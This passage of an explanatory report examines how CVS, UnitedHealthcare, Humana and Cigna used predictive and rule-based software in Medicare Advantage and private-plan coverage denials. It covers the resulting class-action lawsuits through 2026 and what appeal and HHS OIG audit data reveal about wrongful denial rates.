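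CVS started the program in Ohio and Kentucky and had approved it in 16 states by the end of 2022. It first expected to save $10 million to $15 million over three years. By November 2021, with plans to expand, it had raised the projection to $77.3 million. If the program succeeded, CVS planned to set up a medical review team and evaluate the team partly on how much it reduced stays in nursing and rehabilitation facilities. That target would have rewarded the team for shortening necessary stays as well as unnecessary ones. CVS ended the program in 2023.

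### A UnitedHealthcare test that increased denials

UnitedHealthcare's "auto authorization" model sorted requests into those to approve automatically and those to send to staff for review, based partly on the service's existing denial rate, the labor that automation could save, and the potential for what the company called "Fraud, Waste and Abuse". Using the existing denial rate can reinforce past practice, because services that staff often deny go to staff more often, and the resulting denials help keep the rate high.

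In April 2021 the committee that oversaw prior authorization at UnitedHealthcare learned the results of an early test. Staff handled cases faster and denied more of them. The minutes attributed the additional denials to "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review", meaning facts in the record that counted against the request. The subcommittee notes that clinicians still made the denials, but made more of them when they used the technology.

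The company's explanation is plausible, since a hurried reviewer could easily overlook a therapist's note that a patient can already walk and dress without help. But hurried reviewers should also overlook evidence in a patient's favor, such as a fall the night before. If the software had helped them find both kinds of evidence, some earlier denials should have become approvals. The minutes, as the subcommittee quotes them, mention only evidence against patients. The original reviewers may have erred mostly on the generous side, or the new process may have corrected mistakes in only one direction, like an insurer's chart review that only adds codes. A doctor could have settled this by rereading a sample of cases handled with and without the software, not knowing which were which.

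In May, UnitedHealthcare committee members worried about the cost of more manual review in the Medicare Advantage business. They tentatively approved the model and agreed to consider later whether to send some requests to staff instead of deciding them automatically.

The committee had already approved another tool, Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, in April. It points clinicians to the relevant evidence in a patient's record, and it cut six to ten minutes from each review in the company's tests. When members asked whether the software might introduce bias, they learned that the doctor or nurse was responsible for checking the evidence. It is unclear whether clinicians will use any of the time saved to look for evidence the tool left out.

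### Predicting who will appeal

In December 2022 UnitedHealthcare employees met to discuss using machine learning on requests for post-acute care. By then the company had seen "a high level of appeals and appeal overturn rates", according to one email. The overturn rate is the share of appealed denials that are reversed. The employees wanted to identify cases likely to be appealed and "take action earlier".

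Their emails can be read in two ways. On the first reading, the appeals were useful evidence of where reviewers went wrong. One employee described the goal as "making the correct decision early in the process", which would spare patients a wrongful denial and the company an appeal. The group also thought naviHealth's online questionnaire could help by collecting more complete medical information at the start.

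The notes from a January 2023 meeting also include the question of how the company might alter its clinical review "to change the outcome of the appeal". The subcommittee suspects the company may have wanted to correct only the denials that patients would contest. If so, a model could improve the company's record on appeals without helping most of the patients the company had wrongly refused.

For example, suppose a company issues 1,000 denials, 200 of them wrong, and one patient in ten appeals. Of the 100 who appeal, the 20 who were wrongly denied win and the other 80 lose, so the overturn rate is 20 percent. If a model identifies those 20 in advance and the company approves their care, the overturn rate falls to zero, but the other 180 wrongly denied patients still go without coverage. A model that predicted which denials a fair reviewer would reverse, whether or not the patient appealed,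 could help all 200.

Insurers have a reason to care about the rate itself. According to a Humana training presentation, reversals by Maximus, the outside company that reviews appeals for Medicare, affect a plan's star rating, which members use to choose among plans. The emails only describe an idea under discussion, and the subcommittee found no evidence that UnitedHealthcare carried it out. CVS called predicting the volume of appeals a "top priority" in March 2020 but never put its model into use.

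### UnitedHealthcare's denial rates from 2019 to 2022

UnitedHealthcare denied a much larger share of requests for post-acute care while it was developing these tools. The table shows its denials before any appeal. Inpatient rehabilitation facilities provide more intensive therapy than nursing facilities, and long-term acute care hospitals treat critically ill patients who need extended hospital care.

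| Year | All post-acute care | Skilled nursing facility | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term acute care hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8.7% | 1.4% | 43.6% | 53.7% |
| 2020 | 10.9% | 4.1% | 41.8% | 50.9% |
| 2021 | 16.3% | 7.3% | 55.4% | 69.2% |
| 2022 | 22.7% | 12.6% | 71.4% | 83.7% |

Denials for skilled nursing facilities rose from about 3,000 in 2019 to about 34,000 in 2022. The company's overall denial rate rose only from 7.3 to 7.6 percent, so the change did not show in the figures that insurers had to report to Medicare.

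These rates cover decisions about admission, not length of stay. If UnitedHealthcare approved a patient's admission to a nursing facility and her coverage then ended on the day nH Predict had forecast, her case still counts as an approval.

It is unclear whether software caused the rise. The subcommittee did not show that the auto-authorization model handled post-acute requests. Also, 2022 was the first full year that naviHealth managed these requests for UnitedHealthcare. naviHealth brought its own staff, questionnaire and procedures as well as nH Predict, which UnitedHealthcare says did not decide admissions. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for nursing facilities had also started unusually low, and even in 2022 it was lower than CVS's rate in any of the four years.

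Denials can rise quickly without new software, as they did at Humana. Its denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose from 39.9 percent in 2020 to 61.4 percent in 2022. In late 2021 the company held training sessions for more than 120 reviewers, using sample cases in which the correct answer was to deny, and in one presentation it stressed that these hospitals were a "high cost intervention". The subcommittee found no documents linking the increase to predictive technology. Part of the increase was probably a return to normal after the pandemic, since the 2019 rate was 57.3 percent.

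UnitedHealthcare's own explanation is less convincing. A spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare that the subcommittee had ignored Medicare criteria "demanding greater scrutiny around post-acute care". The subcommittee found that the criteria for admission had not changed substantially since at least 2019, except when Medicare temporarily relaxed some of them during the pandemic. It also found no sign that members' need for such care had fallen. So something in the company's practice must have changed, whether its software, its staff or its instructions to them.

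UnitedHealthcare processed more than four times as many requests for home care in 2022 as in 2021. It attributed the growth partly to new prior authorization requirements for home care that had not needed it before. The growth might also suggest that the company was sending patients home instead of to nursing facilities, but the subcommittee could not tell how many of these patients had first asked for a nursing facility.

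Figures for June 2024 suggest that the higher denial rates mostly persisted. UnitedHealthcare denied 12.9 percent of requests for skilled nursing facilities and 66 percent of those for inpatient rehabilitation, according to a bipartisan letter from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). MedCity News (2026) gives the company's rate for long-term acute care hospitals as 71 percent. The senators wrote that the disparities had endured or worsened, but two of these three rates were lower than in 2022. CVS's rates rose from 48.1 to 51 percent for rehabilitation and from 72.5 to 80 percent for long-term hospitals. The June figures cover only one month and may differ from those for a full year.

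In November 2026 UnitedHealth released an internal review that found minor problems in how UnitedHealthcare develops its medical policies. *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) pointed out that the review did not evaluate how the company applies those policies, so it could not explain the denial rates.

### How Cigna's doctors denied claims in batches

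Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system checks claims after the patient has received care and the doctor has sent the bill. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described it in a 2023 investigation based on internal records and interviews with former employees. Cigna keeps a list of tests and procedures, along with the diagnoses for which it considers each one acceptable. A program compares the diagnosis on each claim for a listed procedure with those on the list. If it finds a match, Cigna can pay the claim automatically.

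If they do not match, the program flags the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director in a batch with others. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Former Cigna doctors said they signed the batches electronically without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said. The patient then receives a letter with the doctor's signature, stating that the care was not medically necessary.

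Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At three minutes a claim, the reviews would have taken 15,000 hours, the work of about 45 full-time doctors over the same two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards with the number of PxDx cases each had handled. The records do not include the number of claims the system approved, so nobody outside Cigna can calculate its denial rate.

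Alan Muney, a former pediatrician whom Cigna hired in 2010 to look for savings, developed PxDx with his team. Reviewing and denying a claim the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small bills unchecked. PxDx reduced the cost of checking them to almost nothing. Muney said it let Cigna turn down claims it already had a right to deny, and had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars".

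Denying claims can save Cigna money even when the denials are wrong. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If it denied 100 flagged claims of $300 each, it would withhold $30,000, and about five patients would appeal. If all five won and each appeal cost another $300 to handle, Cigna would spend $3,000 and keep $27,000, whether or not the other 95 denials were correct.

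Cigna made a calculation of this kind in 2014, when it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It had been paying for the test for every condition without review. In a company presentation, Cigna estimated that PxDx would reject more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million. It acknowledged that the denials would "create a negative customer experience" and might leave patients with higher bills. Cigna added the test. The savings estimate did not depend on how many of the tests were useless, though some may well have been.

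Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. It called the claim that its doctors rejected cases without examining them "incorrect", but declined to give details. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who now helps doctors in disputes with insurers, doubted that the system was meant to speed up payment, because Cigna had been paying these claims before. The figures support him, at least for the nerve test. Cigna also said PxDx did not deny anyone care, because the patient had already received it. That is true of the visit being billed, but a patient left with the bill may hesitate before the next test.

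Patients have since sued Cigna over the system. State officials in Maryland told ProPublica that PxDx, as the reporters described it, raised "some red flags" because the state's law expects an insurer's doctors to consider each case flexibly. Muney said that no doctor or nurse reviewed "the PXDX stuff".

A list of codes also cannot account for a condition that a doctor has not yet diagnosed. In the fall of 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor ordered a blood test for vitamin D, which found a deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which only a test could have shown. Seven months after the blood test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated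 that 19 out of 20 patients would not appeal such a denial.

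## 2023 to 2026: the lawsuits over denial algorithms

In 2023 patients filed proposed class actions against three large insurers over software's role in denials. Patients sued Cigna over its PxDx system on July 24 and UnitedHealth over nH Predict on November 14 (Albarazi, 2026, *The High-Stakes Healthcare AI Battles To Watch In 2026*). Members also sued Humana, another naviHealth customer, that year.

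In a class action, a few named people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, if the judge agrees that the cases are similar enough to decide together. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that all three insurers were still defending their suits in late September 2026. No court has yet found in any of these suits that an algorithm wrongfully denied care. The main rulings so far concern which claims the patients may pursue and which documents an insurer must hand over.

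### Lokken v. UnitedHealth and the promise that physicians decide

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. Potter writes that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff. The suit names eight patients, and the estates of at least five of them now bring their claims.

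The patients allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict instead of doctors to deny care. UnitedHealth says this is false. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company admits that Lokken's records show the fractures, that someone appealed on his behalf, and that it did not cover the care he received after the denial, but it denies that it owes anyone anything.

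The suit began with seven claims. One alleged breach of the insurance contract, and another alleged breach of the duty of good faith implied in every contract. The others included unjust enrichment, insurance bad faith and violations of state laws on insurance practices and unfair competition. UnitedHealth asked the court to dismiss all seven, partly because the Medicare Act overrides most state law on Medicare Advantage plans.

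The case of the 80-year-old woman with the broken hip shows why Congress might want that. If she sued under a state law against unfair claims handling, the court would have to decide whether her plan had treated her fairly when it stopped paying for the nursing facility. But Medicare already has rules on when a plan may stop paying, and its own system of appeals. A state court applying a different standard could find a plan liable for a decision that Medicare allowed.

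On February 13, 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims for this reason. The patients' statutory claims might have survived under *Wehbi*, an earlier decision that left states some authority over pharmacy benefits. Tunheim declined to extend *Wehbi* to coverage decisions because Medicare's standards for those are more specific and leave no part of the subject to the states, according to the law firm AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*.

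He let the two contract claims proceed because they concerned UnitedHealth's own promises to its members. According to the patients, the Evidence of Coverage, the document that gives members the terms of their plan, said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. A court can decide whether the company kept that promise without deciding whether Medicare required it to pay for a particular stay. State contract law sets no standard of its own here and only holds the company to what it wrote.

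The two surviving claims are narrow. Tunheim had dismissed parts of them, and when UnitedHealth asked for permission to seek reconsideration, he refused but confirmed that the contract claims covered only breaches of the Evidence of Coverage. So the patients avoided the Medicare Act by suing mainly over who made the decisions, since the Act largely leaves it to Medicare's own appeals to settle whether the decisions were right.

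### What UnitedHealth had to hand over

UnitedHealth next tried to limit discovery, the stage at which each side must give the other relevant documents. In August 2025 it asked the court to split discovery into two steps. The first would cover only whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in decisions about the named patients' nursing-facility care. UnitedHealth could then ask for judgment before anyone examined the rest of its business.

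If a medical director had signed each of the patients' denials, UnitedHealth's plan to split discovery might have ended the suit before the patients' lawyers saw any staff targets or savings projections. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins, who manages the evidence in the case, rejected the plan in her *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025). She found that a split would cause delay and repeated disputes about which step a document belonged to, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

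The argument over scope continued until March 9, 2026, when Elkins, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, ruled on seven categories of documents that the patients wanted. The main rulings were as follows.

| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing-facility claims | Policies, procedures and staff training since January 2017 | The same material for rehabilitation and long-term hospitals |
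| nH Predict | Design goals, expected benefits, how it works and who developed it | Data, rules, source code and medical guidelines |
| Money | Papers on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and projected savings on those claims | Company-wide revenue, profits and valuation |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
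| Oversight | The AI Review Board's papers on nH Predict, its members' names, and government investigations of AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |

UnitedHealth had objected to producing anything from before July 2019, when it started using nH Predict. Elkins wanted the earlier records for comparison. If the company rewrote its training, targets or denial procedures when it adopted the tool, that would be circumstantial evidence of the tool's purpose.

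She let UnitedHealth withhold the records on rehabilitation and long-term hospitals because Allysia Druga had stated in her declaration that naviHealth does not use nH Predict there, and the patients had no evidence to the contrary. Yet UnitedHealthcare's denial rates were by far the highest for those facilities and rose sharply between 2019 and 2022. The documents in this case are unlikely to show why the rates rose.

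The order also excluded documents on whether nH Predict met generally accepted standards of medical practice, because Elkins considered that request too broad. The patients' lawyers may therefore learn much more about what managers hoped to gain from the tool than about whether its forecasts were medically sound. Without the data or the code, an expert cannot rerun the forecasts for past patients to see how often they were wrong.

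UnitedHealth missed the original March 30 deadline. It blamed the volume of data and the difficulty of collecting almost nine years of records, and Elkins gave it until April 29, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. In May she granted another short extension, which the patients did not oppose.

### The 2026 dispute over approved rates

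The patients' lawyers have proposed two ways to calculate what UnitedHealth owes if it broke its promise of review by clinicians. The first would compensate patients for the losses the breach caused, presumably including care they paid for themselves. The second would refund part of the price of every member's plan, on the theory that a plan without that review was worth less than members paid. The lawyers call this overpayment a "price premium".

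The results could be very different. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 members, each pays $30 a month, and 20 lose coverage too early and pay $8,000 each for further care. Compensation for that care would total $160,000, all going to those 20. If the promised review accounted for 5 percent of the plan's value, the refund would total $18,000 for the year, or $18 per member. The refund would give the patients who lost coverage far less, but a court could calculate it without examining anyone's recovery.

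Relying on a plan's description of who would review claims is a considerable advantage in a class action, because every member of the plan presumably received the same description. UnitedHealth argues, among other defences, that the patients' claims involve "highly individualized facts and circumstances" and cannot be tried together. Whether Lokken still needed skilled nursing on a certain day is one such individual fact.

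Many members pay no premium for their plan, so a refund based on their own payments would give them nothing. The government pays most of the price, which depends partly on the plan's bid. In March 2026 the patients asked for all of UnitedHealth's bids since 2017 and the data behind the forecasts of post-acute care in those bids.

UnitedHealth responded with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally bars ordinary lawsuits challenging prices that a government regulator has approved. In its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), the company argued that the patients had changed their theory. By its account, they explained on April 30 that misstatements in the bids had led Medicare to approve artificially high rates. UnitedHealth called the theory baseless and pointed out that no fraud claim remained in the case.

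The patients answered that they had complained of overpayment from the start. Their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) traces this theory to the original complaint of November 2023 and to a July 2024 disclosure that used the words "price premium". The deadline for new defences had passed more than a year earlier. The patients also said UnitedHealth had tried to make their consent to the new defence a condition of responding to their document requests.

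The patients had a helpful precedent in a case against the insurer Farmers, also before Tunheim. The court had refused to let Farmers add the same defence late. It later held that the doctrine did not protect a practice Farmers had not disclosed to the regulator. If that reasoning applies here, the defence depends largely on what UnitedHealth told Medicare about nH Predict. The patients said they would have sought more evidence on this if the company had raised the defence in time.

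Elkins sided with UnitedHealth after a 41-minute hearing on September 1, 2026, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026). She issued no written opinion. Her ruling allows the company to raise the defence but does not decide whether it has merit. UnitedHealth added the defence to its answer three days later.

Besides their relevance to damages, the bids could help establish who gained from shorter stays. They would show how much nursing-facility care UnitedHealth told the government to expect, which the patients could compare with the savings it projected from naviHealth. If the company counted those savings in its bids, the lower bids would have returned some of the money to the government and to members as extra benefits, whereas leaving them out would have let it keep more. Neither result would prove that the denials were wrong.

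### How the dates have moved

Tunheim has not yet certified a class in *Lokken*. The class certification dates in the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) of May 21 are several months later than those in its *Scheduling Order* (2025) of October.

| Step | Deadline set in October 2025 | Deadline set in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' expert reports on the class | May 15, 2026 | September 14, 2026 |
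| UnitedHealth's expert reports on the class | August 28, 2026 | December 10, 2026 |
| Patients' motion to certify the class | September 18, 2026 | December 31, 2026 |

Under the May order, the parties would finish collecting facts in March 2027, request any judgment without trial by July 29 and be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. When Elkins allowed the new defence, she also gave the patients until October 14, 2026 to submit expert reports and told both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines. Georgetown Law's case tracker lists another scheduling order on September 18, so some of the May dates have probably moved again.

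Even on the May schedule, a trial would begin more than five years after Lokken broke his leg. Most of the people named in the suit were old and ill when their coverage ended, and in July 2026 their lawyers again asked the court to substitute parties.

### Barrows v. Humana and the failure to disclose

The Humana suit concerns post-acute care and makes much the same accusation. Judge Rebecca Grady Jennings, in Kentucky, ruled on Humana's motion to dismiss on August 15, 2025, six months after Tunheim's decision. She let the members pursue claims for breach of contract, breach of good faith, fraud and unjust enrichment, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025).

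Her reasoning resembled Tunheim's. The members' legal claims mostly concerned whether their contract allowed Humana to use artificial intelligence to review insurance claims, not whether Medicare entitled them to a benefit, so federal law did not override those legal claims, as *Judge* (Mealey's, 2025) explains. *Humana can't escape claims of improper AI use to deny benefits* (Miller, 2025) describes the accusation as a failure to disclose the use of AI.

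But Jennings applied the idea more generously. The unjust enrichment claim survived in Kentucky and failed in Minnesota, although both suits concern private Medicare plans and naviHealth's tool. If the members can prove that Humana misled them about who or what reviewed their claims, they may not need a specific contractual promise. They would presumably still have to show that the use of software was important enough for Humana to disclose, and that Humana's silence harmed them.

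These rulings come from trial courts in different parts of the country. Neither judge has to follow the other, and an appeals court could later reject either view. Georgetown Law's *Barrows et al v. Humana Inc* lists 36 major filings in the Humana case, most recently a scheduling order of July 17, 2026, compared with 49 in *Lokken*, the UnitedHealth suit.

### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna and the meaning of a signature

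The patients in the Cigna case had private insurance, not Medicare, and the main federal law is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), which governs health plans that employers provide. It lets members sue for benefits due under the plan and requires those who run the plan to act in the members' interest.

In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd, in California, granted Cigna's motion to dismiss in part and let the rest of the case continue. At this stage a judge assumes that the patients' factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would then give them a legal claim, so Drozd did not find that Cigna's doctors had failed to read the insurance claims. Some trade reports mistakenly call the ruling a summary judgment, which comes later, after both sides have gathered evidence, and can decide a case without a trial.

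The surviving claims under ERISA depend on plan language that leaves decisions about medical necessity to a medical director. Unlike in *Lokken*, both sides can agree that a Cigna doctor signed the denials. ProPublica reported that the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The court may have to decide whether a doctor who approves a batch of denials that a program selected has determined anything about the patients in it.

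Cigna could argue that its doctors exercised their judgment in advance, when they decided which diagnoses justified each test, so a claim for a test with an unlisted diagnosis needs no more thought than a claim for a treatment the plan excludes. This argument is strongest when the diagnosis is enough to decide whether the test is justified, and much weaker for someone like Nick van Terheyden, whose doctor ordered a vitamin D test to find out whether he had a deficiency.

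The *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026) removed one of the three remaining named patients on August 12 without giving a reason. It left intact the claims of the other two, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch, and those of the proposed class. Two people are enough to represent a class if their claims are typical of it, but the defendant then has only two sets of facts to attack. If the court found both patients unsuitable, the lawyers would have to find someone else.

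Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by late August, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) from both sides' lawyers. This suit shares documents and witnesses with *Snyder v. Cigna*, another proposed class action over PxDx that patients filed in Connecticut in November 2023. Each Cigna witness testifies only once for both suits, and the lawyers had questioned at least eight by late August.

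The April *Scheduling Order* (2026) from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California set a deadline of October 15, 2026 for the motion to certify a class. In August, both sides asked to move the deadline to October 29 because Cigna's last corporate witness was not available until mid-October. Under that proposal, arguments about class certification would continue until March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027, about a week before *Lokken* was due to be ready for trial.

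### What a verdict could establish

The patients could win even if they should not have received the care. The table shows how a denial can be right or wrong whether or not the insurer kept its promise about who would decide.

| How the insurer reached the denial | The patient qualified for coverage | The patient did not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| A physician judged the case | Wrong decision, promise kept | Right decision, promise kept |
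| Software decided and a physician signed | Wrong decision, promise broken | Right decision, promise broken |

The class actions mainly concern whether an algorithm or a person made the coverage decisions, while Medicare appeals concern whether the patient's condition justified the care. When a judge ordered Frances Walter's insurer to pay for more than three weeks of nursing care, the ruling was about her condition and would have been just as correct if no one had run nH Predict. The widely quoted "90 percent error rate" in the *Lokken* complaint also comes from appeals, and it does not show who or what made the original decisions.

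The bottom right cell shows why the overpayment theory is so useful to the patients. A woman who did not qualify for more nursing care lost no benefit when the software ended it, so UnitedHealth can say the broken promise did her no harm. Under the overpayment theory, she still suffered a loss because she paid for a review she did not get. Under ERISA, a court that finds Cigna's process inadequate can send a claim back for a proper review, but a doctor who reads the whole file might deny it again.

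The top left cell is a greater concern for anyone who wants to know whether these systems served patients. Suppose naviHealth's 1 percent target led coordinators to refer more patients for possible denial, and a physician then read every record and made an honest decision. Some of those decisions would still be wrong, and UnitedHealth could win the case because a physician had made every decision, even if the target had cut short stays that patients needed.

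A court could also rule against an insurer whose forecasting tool pursued the right goal and made better decisions than the doctors it replaced. Even if the tool approved every patient who still needed care, the insurer would break its promise if the tool issued denials without a clinician.

The lawsuit may still make public some evidence of what UnitedHealth was trying to maximise, even though the jury would only have to decide whether the company kept its promises. UnitedHealth's design papers, savings projections and staff evaluations bear directly on that goal. But parties exchange such documents privately, and outsiders usually see only what someone files in open court. The *Lokken* docket already includes disputes over sealing. If UnitedHealth settled before trial, most of the documents it has produced since April could stay private.

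## 2022 to 2026: what appeals and audits show about wrongful denials

In the first paragraph of their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the patients suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict allege that the company knew the tool had a "90% error rate". They base the figure on a later allegation that insurers and federal administrative judges reverse more than 90 percent of denials on appeal. They make that allegation "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but cannot yet prove.

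The 90 percent is therefore the share of appealed denials that were overturned. nH Predict forecasts a number of days, so its error would be the gap between the forecast and the days a patient needed. The forecast could be accurate even if the doctor who ended coverage misjudged the patient's condition. UnitedHealth Group denied the allegation in September 2026 and said it could not tell which denials the patients meant, because the figure seemed to cover the whole market.

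### From 180 reversals to 100,000 denials

The patients also allege that only about 0.2 percent of members appeal. Suppose both figures are right and UnitedHealth issues 100,000 denials. Patients appeal 200 of them and win 180. If the reviewers decided those appeals correctly, 180 of the denials were wrong and 20 were right, but nobody has checked the other 99,800. The company's error rate could be anywhere from 0.18 percent, if all of those were right, to 99.98 percent, if all of them were wrong.

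The 0.2 percent also comes from a different kind of insurance. The patients took it from an analysis of 2021 data on Affordable Care Act plans, whose members are mostly too young for Medicare. KFF, a health policy research organization, published that analysis in February 2023. Medicare Advantage members appeal far more often. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) counts 4.1 million requests that insurers denied in full or in part in 2024. Members and their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of these denials (about 470,000), and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7 percent of those they appealed (about 380,000). The share of wrong denials could therefore be anywhere from 9.3 to 97.8 percent, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong.

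The overturn rate probably exaggerates how often insurers are wrong, because patients are more likely to appeal when their doctor thinks a denial is absurd than when the doctor half agrees with it. But the number of reversals understates how many mistakes insurers make, because many patients with strong cases never appeal. The Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* reports that nearly a third of the calls to one advocacy group's helpline are about denials, and that some callers don't know how to begin an appeal.

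The table shows two invented insurers that each issue 1,000 denials, receive 30 appeals and reverse 27.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 130 | 900 |
| Wrong denials that patients appeal | 27 (21%) | 27 (3%) |
| Correct denials | 870 | 100 |
| Correct denials that patients appeal | 3 (0.3%) | 3 (3%) |
| Overturn rate | 90% | 90% |

Insurer B's patients are equally likely to appeal whether or not they have a good case. At Insurer A, patients with a good case are 60 times as likely to appeal as patients without one, which is hard to believe. If they were ten times as likely, a 90 percent overturn rate would mean that 47 percent of denials were wrong. So a very high overturn rate is some evidence of frequent mistakes, if insurers reverse only the denials that were wrong.

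A denial overturned on appeal may not have been wrongful. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor sent with the appeal. An insurer may also reverse a denial because any denial it upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts its star rating.

Insurers reverse their own denials less often where no automatic outside review follows. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives overturn rates for 2025 of 67 percent in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in Medicaid managed care and 43 percent in Affordable Care Act plans. The prospect of outside review may lead Medicare Advantage plans to read the file properly, or to concede cases they still think they decided correctly.

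### A random sample of denials

A better method is to sample denials at random, whether or not anyone appealed them. The health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) did this in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). It sampled 250 prior authorization denials, 247 of them eligible, that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Together, these insurers covered nearly 80 percent of Medicare Advantage members.

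Coding experts compared each request with Medicare's coverage rules, and a physician reviewed the cases that depended on medical need. If the physician thought the care was necessary, a panel of three physicians had to agree before HHS OIG counted it as necessary. HHS OIG estimated that 13.3 percent of the denied requests met Medicare's rules, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.9 to 19.3 percent. At that rate, the 15 insurers would have wrongly denied about 85,000 requests in a year.

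This procedure slightly favored the insurers, because one physician could find care unnecessary but only a panel could find it necessary. But some of the 13.3 percent may not have broken any rule. CMS let insurers use their own clinical criteria that did not contradict Medicare's, and its guidance was too vague for HHS OIG to tell which denials CMS would have considered improper.

Several mistakes came from such rigid criteria. One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare has no such limit, and the physicians found the patient could not walk safely with only a cane. Another insurer refused to approve a rehabilitation hospital for a patient who had had surgery for a broken femur, and suggested a nursing facility or home care instead. The physicians concluded the patient needed closer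 medical supervision, partly because of pneumonia.

HHS OIG did not report whether software had applied these criteria, though a program could easily apply a rule like the one about walkers. Its separate sample of unpaid bills included a clearer case of a software error. One insurer's system should have sent certain physical therapy bills to staff but rejected at least one without sending it. The insurer noticed the error only after HHS OIG asked for the file, and then estimated that the same error might have affected 163 other bills.

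Insurers reversed only about one in five of the mistaken authorization denials within three months, and these reversals made up 2.8 percent of all denials. But insurers reversed every mistaken denial in the sample that a patient or doctor appealed.

The same report suggests that some successful appeals did not involve a mistaken denial. In 2018, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 5.7 percent of their authorization denials after an appeal. That is about twice the 2.8 percent that HHS OIG found both mistaken and reversed, so perhaps only half of the successful appeals concerned requests that its reviewers would have approved. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different years and the confidence interval for the 2.8 percent runs from 1.4 to 5.7 percent.

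The 13.3 percent figure is still the best estimate of how often a Medicare Advantage denial was wrong in 2019, but it covers all services. The sample had too few nursing-facility cases for a separate estimate.

### Post-acute care in June 2024

In June 2026, HHS OIG published two studies of post-acute care. Providers had asked for the studies because they felt that overall denial rates hid their experience, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*. The studies used requests from June 2024 at 19 insurers with 29.3 million members, about 86 percent of Medicare Advantage enrollment, according to PALTmed (2026), an association of clinicians who work in post-acute care.

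The nursing-facility figures below are from HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. The others are from HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* and from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), which summarizes both studies. The last column repeats the earlier calculation, which assumes that insurers decided every appeal correctly.

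| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned | Possible share of denials that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term acute care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |

Almost all the denials in the nursing-facility row were overturned on appeal. This is surprising because insurers that refuse only one request in eight should be refusing the weakest ones, and those denials should hold up well. HHS OIG urged CMS to fix any "breakdowns" in the first review.

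Price could be part of the explanation. According to KFF, the average payment for a stay in traditional Medicare in 2023 was $16,000 for a nursing facility, $24,000 for inpatient rehabilitation and $43,000 for a long-term hospital. Insurers reversed themselves less often on the more expensive stays, where they save more by defending a denial. But the facilities also treat different patients under different criteria, so the pattern does not prove that money was the reason.

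In a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations noted that the company denied 66 percent of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, compared with an average of 41 percent at the 16 smaller insurers. UnitedHealthcare also reversed 99.7 percent of the nursing-facility denials that members appealed.

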